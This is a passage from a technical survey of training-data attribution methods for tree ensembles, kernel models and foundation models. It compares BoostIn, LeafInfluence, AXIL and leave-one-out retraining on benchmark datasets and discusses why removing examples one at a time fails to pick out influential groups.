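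Like an influence function, LeafInfluence replaces the removal with a derivative, which measures how fast the query's loss changes as the example's training weight changes. A small enough change in weight moves no split (unless two splits are exactly tied), so it is safe to assume fixed splits when calculating the derivative. That assumption can fail when the example is removed entirely, as the table shows. A shortcut, LeafInfSP, is much faster because it ignores the effect on other examples' predictions.

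Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, adapted two more methods from neural networks. BoostIn is a version of TracIn that treats the model after each added tree as a checkpoint. A tree adds to an example's score only if the example and the query share a leaf. With half the squared error as the loss and no regularisation, a shared leaf contributes

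$$\eta\,\frac{r_q\,(r_i-\bar r)}{m},$$

where $r_i$ is the example's remaining error before the tree, $\bar r$ is the average of these errors in the leaf, $m$ is the number of training examples there, and $r_q$ is the query's error after the tree. All errors are targets minus predictions. The contribution is positive when the example pulls the leaf's value in the direction that the query needs.

TREX describes each input by the leaves it reaches, then trains a simpler kernel model on these descriptions to imitate the boosted trees. The simpler model's prediction is a sum with one term per training example, the example's weight times its similarity to the query. To score an example, TREX removes its term and records the change in loss. TreeSim scores examples by similarity alone, without training a simpler model, and makes the score positive if the example has the query's label and negative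 if it does not. All of these methods assume that the trees' splits are fixed.

### The comparison on 22 datasets

Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods: leave-one-out, subset averaging, LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, LeafInfSP, BoostIn, TREX and TreeSim. They used 22 datasets (14 for classification and 8 for regression) and four tree libraries (LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and Scikit-learn). For subset averaging, they trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70 per cent of the training data. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for the larger datasets, so the main results come from 13 smaller ones.

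Each of the five tests involved changing or inspecting the examples a method picked out. Four measured how much the loss rose after retraining, and the fifth counted the wrong labels found. The single-query tests used 100 randomly chosen queries per dataset.

| Test | Examples changed or inspected | Methods with the best average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, one query | top 0.1 to 2% | LeafRefit, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close behind |
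| Changing labels to a chosen one, one query | top 0.1 to 2% | LeafRefit, followed by a group that included LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
| Removal, many queries | top 5 to 50% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |
| Randomly changing labels, many queries | top 5 to 50% | BoostIn |
| Finding wrong labels after corrupting 40% | lowest 5 to 30% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP |

BoostIn was the best method overall, though not in every test. Removing the examples it ranked highest for many queries raised the loss 2.2 times as much as removing random examples, compared with 1.7 times for LeafInfSP. BoostIn ranked lower in the label-edit tests, although it raised the loss about as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim did. Inspecting the examples with the highest loss, without any attribution, found wrong labels almost as well as BoostIn did.

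Leave-one-out did poorly throughout. Removing its top examples for a single query raised the loss only slightly more than removing random ones. Subset averaging did well in the same test on the smaller datasets, but its relative performance fell when Brophy and colleagues included the larger ones, probably because of sampling error, since 4,000 runs have to provide scores for many more examples.

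BoostIn's clearest advantage is its speed. The table shows the time in seconds, including setup, to score every training example for one query on four of the 13 smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | BoostIn | TREX | Subset averaging | Leave-one-out | LeafInfluence | LeafRefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.420 | 101 | 21 | 48 | 70 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.175 | 0.269 | 469 | 101 | 346 | 463 |
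| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.522 | 1.201 | 2,724 | 3,064 | 6,313 | 7,935 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 0.212 | 0.837 | 449 | 3,250 | 33,430 | 35,359 |

Brophy and colleagues describe BoostIn as four orders of magnitude faster than LeafInfluence, but the ratio ranges from about 1,300 on a small dataset about the energy use of buildings to about 158,000 on Credit. LeafInfluence was designed to avoid retraining, yet it was slower than leave-one-out retraining on all 13 datasets. It follows each change through every later tree, which takes a lot of computation, and the libraries' own training code is probably much better optimised. The slow methods can reuse most of their setup for further queries, so the gap in time per query narrows as the number of queries grows.

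### Why leave-one-out failed on groups

Brophy and colleagues removed training examples one at a time, following the leave-one-out ranking. The first removal raised the query's loss more than the first removal by any other method they tried. On average, though, removing the top two examples raised the loss less than removing only the top one, and further removals added little.

The same thing happens in the five-point example. Leave-one-out ranks the training examples at 1 and 2 highest, because removing either one lowers the prediction from 8.4 to 2.6. Removing both lowers it only to 5.2. Each score is correct only while the other example is present, because removing either one changes the tree.

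These jumps act much like seed noise, even when training is deterministic. In a large dataset, many removals can move a split, so the top of a leave-one-out ranking tends to contain the examples whose removal happened to move splits in a way that worsened the prediction for the query. Brophy and colleagues confirmed that removing one example changed how often training examples shared leaves with the query.

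LeafRefit is leave-one-out with the tree splits held fixed, and it chose much better groups of examples to remove. It ignores the jumps in prediction that occur when splits change, so its ranking depends on which examples tend to share leaves with the query. Rescoring the remaining examples after each removal improved every method except random choice, but BoostIn and LeafRefit still outperformed leave-one-out once the group grew large enough.

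Leave-one-out still correctly gives the effect of removing a single example. LeafRefit gets this wrong when it gives the example at 1 no effect. LeafInfluence also estimates single removals poorly, since its scores had only a low correlation with those from leave-one-out. But it is a mistake to use a list of single effects to choose a group, even when each effect is correct.

Measuring how one particular record affected a prediction therefore requires leave-one-out. BoostIn is better for finding the 1 per cent of the data on which a prediction most depends, and subset averaging is also an option on a small dataset.

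Brophy and colleagues conclude that methods with fixed splits generally do better than model-agnostic ones. That conclusion is fair for leave-one-out but too broad for subset averaging. The results are stronger evidence against removing examples one at a time than against retraining. Subset averaging also retrains from scratch, but it combines thousands of models with different splits, so individual jumps in their predictions largely cancel.

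### Newer methods for boosted trees and random forests

Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, a paper they revised in 2026, found an exact formula for boosted trees with squared-error loss. With the splits fixed, every step of training is an average, an addition or a multiplication by a constant. A prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training targets:

$$\hat y_q=k_1y_1+k_2y_2+\dots+k_ny_n.$$

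Boosting starts from the overall average, so each of the five examples above starts with a weight of 0.2. Adding one tree with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weights of the three examples in the query's leaf to $0.2+0.1(1/3-0.2)=0.213$ and lowers the other two to 0.18. The weights still add to 1, and the weighted sum of the examples' target values is the model's prediction, 5.376.

Geertsema and Lu calculate the weights by working backwards through the trees, which takes time proportional to the number of trees times the number of examples. For a model with 100 trees and ten million training examples, they explained ten predictions in 121 seconds.

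A weight gives the exact change in the prediction when an example's target rises by one unit and the splits stay fixed, but not the effect of removing the example. Two examples that share a leaf in every tree have the same weight even if one has a very wrong target, so the weights alone cannot distinguish a bad label from a good one.

They may still be good for finding influential groups. On 20 regression datasets, Geertsema and Lu removed the top 0.1 to 2 per cent of examples for each query, retrained, and measured how far the prediction moved. AXIL was best or statistically tied for best on 18 datasets (clearly best on only five), compared with 11 for BoostIn and 9 for TREX. It was also the fastest method on all 20. The test suits AXIL better than BoostIn, because it measures how far the prediction moves in either direction, whereas BoostIn estimates changes in loss.

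AXIL is now a strong choice for regression with boosted trees. It does not cover boosted classifiers trained with the usual log loss, because they start from the log-odds of the average label, which is not a weighted sum of the labels. BoostIn does cover them. Geertsema and Lu compared AXIL only with other methods designed for trees, so their results add no evidence for or against retraining beyond what Brophy and colleagues reported.

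Random forests are simpler because each tree trains independently and the forest averages their predictions. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) explains that, with fixed splits, a forest's prediction is also a weighted sum of training outcomes. In *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+*, Tang, Levina and Zhu (2025) derive a leave-one-out formula for a forest variant that fits a regularised linear model to each tree's splits. They state that the formula does not give a true leave-one-out estimate because it uses the original trees.

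Tang and colleagues nevertheless found close agreement between the model coefficients from the formula and those from refitting everything, including the trees. They also created an outlier among 240 simulated training examples by shifting one example's outcome. When the shift was at least three standard deviations, the outlier almost always had the highest influence, but finding a large outlier is much easier than ranking ordinary examples. Fixed splits may be a safer assumption for forests than for boosted trees, because a changed split in one tree of a forest does not affect the other trees, and the forest averages over many trees.

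The trees in a forest can also serve as the retrained models. Each tree usually trains on a bootstrap sample of $n$ random draws with replacement, which misses any given example about 37 per cent of the time. *Data-OOB* (Kwon and Zou, 2023) scores an example by how well the trees that missed it predict its label. This requires no training beyond the forest itself, and the whole process took under 2.25 hours on one processor for a million examples with 100 features. On 12 classification datasets, the scores were better at finding wrong labels than several Shapley methods. But they measure how well the rest of the data predicts an example, not how the example affects a query.

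The same trees could in principle estimate removal effects. The trees trained without $z_i$ are a fair sample of the trees in a forest grown without it. Subtracting their average prediction on a query from the whole forest's average estimates how much $z_i$ changed the prediction. This is subset averaging without extra training, and it includes the effect of $z_i$ on the splits. With 800 trees, the standard error would be nearly 5 per cent of the spread in predictions between trees, so estimating most single effects would take a much larger forest.

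### What another kind of model has to supply

Ilyas and Engstrom describe a machine learning pipeline as choosing data, running a learning algorithm on it and measuring an output. Their description does not limit the algorithm to one model family. In practice, a retraining method needs a training routine that can run with examples missing, an output that means the same thing in every run, and enough runs to average out the noise.

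Each of these can be hard to supply. In the school data Tang and colleagues study, the examples are students connected by friendships. Leaving out a student also removes that student's links, which changes the information the model has about everyone else. The analyst has to decide whether those links are part of the example.

A clustering algorithm may call the same group "cluster 1" in one run and "cluster 3" in the next, so a change in a record's cluster number means nothing by itself. An analyst could instead measure how often two particular records end up in the same cluster with and without a third record in the data, since sharing a cluster means the same thing in every run.

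The table lists what researchers have done with retrained models, apart from trees.

| Model | Output | Use of retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | margin or correct answer | subset averaging and datamodels, with up to 300,000 runs |
| Small language models | loss on a text | leave-one-out for 50 sequences, and subset averaging with 1,000 fine-tuning runs |
| Diffusion models | loss or regenerated image | tests of scores from other methods |
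| Music generator | loss on a piece | tests of scores from other methods |

#### Linear, kernel and nearest-neighbour models

Retraining is often unnecessary for the simplest models. Least squares and nearest-neighbour classifiers have exact leave-one-out formulas. For linear models with other smooth losses, *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives an approximation whose error shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$. This approximation resembles an influence function but leaves the removed example out of the Hessian.

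Kernel models predict by comparing a query with every training example. In kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes, let $K$ be the table of similarities between training examples, $k_q$ the list of similarities to the query, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With $A=K+\sigma^2I$ and $\alpha=A^{-1}y$, the prediction is $k_q^\top\alpha$. Without $z_i$, it is exactly

$$k_q^\top\alpha-\frac{[A^{-1}k_q]_i\,\alpha_i}{[A^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

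One matrix inverse is therefore enough to compute how removing any one example affects any number of queries. *Forgetting to Improve* (2026) proves a related result for Gaussian processes, where gradually reducing one example's contribution to zero leads to the exact leave-one-out prediction and variance.

These formulas hold the kernel and the noise variance fixed. If the analyst tuned them on the same data, removing an example might also change the tuning, and only a full rerun would include that effect. Holding a tree's splits fixed leaves out the same kind of change, although kernel settings usually change more smoothly than splits do.

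#### Models that learn from their context

Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples supplied with the query. Their parameters do not change, so removing an example means deleting its row and running the model again. Leave-one-out takes one forward pass per example, without retraining or access to the parameters. It measures the effect of the supplied rows, not the effect of the pretraining data.

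Thousands of forward passes over large tables still take time. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a linear model to the network's activations and applies an influence function to that model. In tests on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 examples in the context, this took about two to three seconds, while leave-one-out took 100 to 1,000 times as long. When 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, TICDA detected them with an area under the curve of 0.88 on one network and 0.89 on another, compared with 0.90 and 0.80 for leave-one-out.

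TICDA's scores had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.67 with leave-one-out effects on the two networks. The 0.67 is for the version that scores an example's influence on itself. The version that scores influence on other queries reached only 0.33 on that network, which is a good reason to run the full set of forward passes when explaining a particular prediction. Unlike TICDA, leave-one-out also works when the activations are hidden.

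#### Generative and language models

Much of the work on generative models adapts gradient methods. Brophy and colleagues cite a version of TracIn for variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it. They also cite influence methods for generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that tries to detect its fakes. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that attribution has spread to diffusion and text-to-image systems. These examples show that people want attribution for such models, but they don't show that retraining methods give useful rankings for them.

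In principle, retraining could work for all of these model families. An autoencoder has a reconstruction loss that an analyst can compare between runs. Generative adversarial networks are harder to compare because they normally give no probability for a particular image, and the same random input can produce unrelated images after separate training runs. The analyst would need another measurement, such as how often the generator produces images with a certain feature. That could show which training data affect the feature, but it would not trace a single generated image back to the data that influenced it.

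For language models, the loss on a fixed text is a convenient output to measure. Pan and colleagues extended access by fine-tuning commercial models, but this does not add evidence about the effects of removing training examples. The number of training runs required is the main obstacle to attribution for a large model's pretraining data. A developer could still leave out whole sources, such as all the text from one website, much as Ghorbani and Zou did with health centres.
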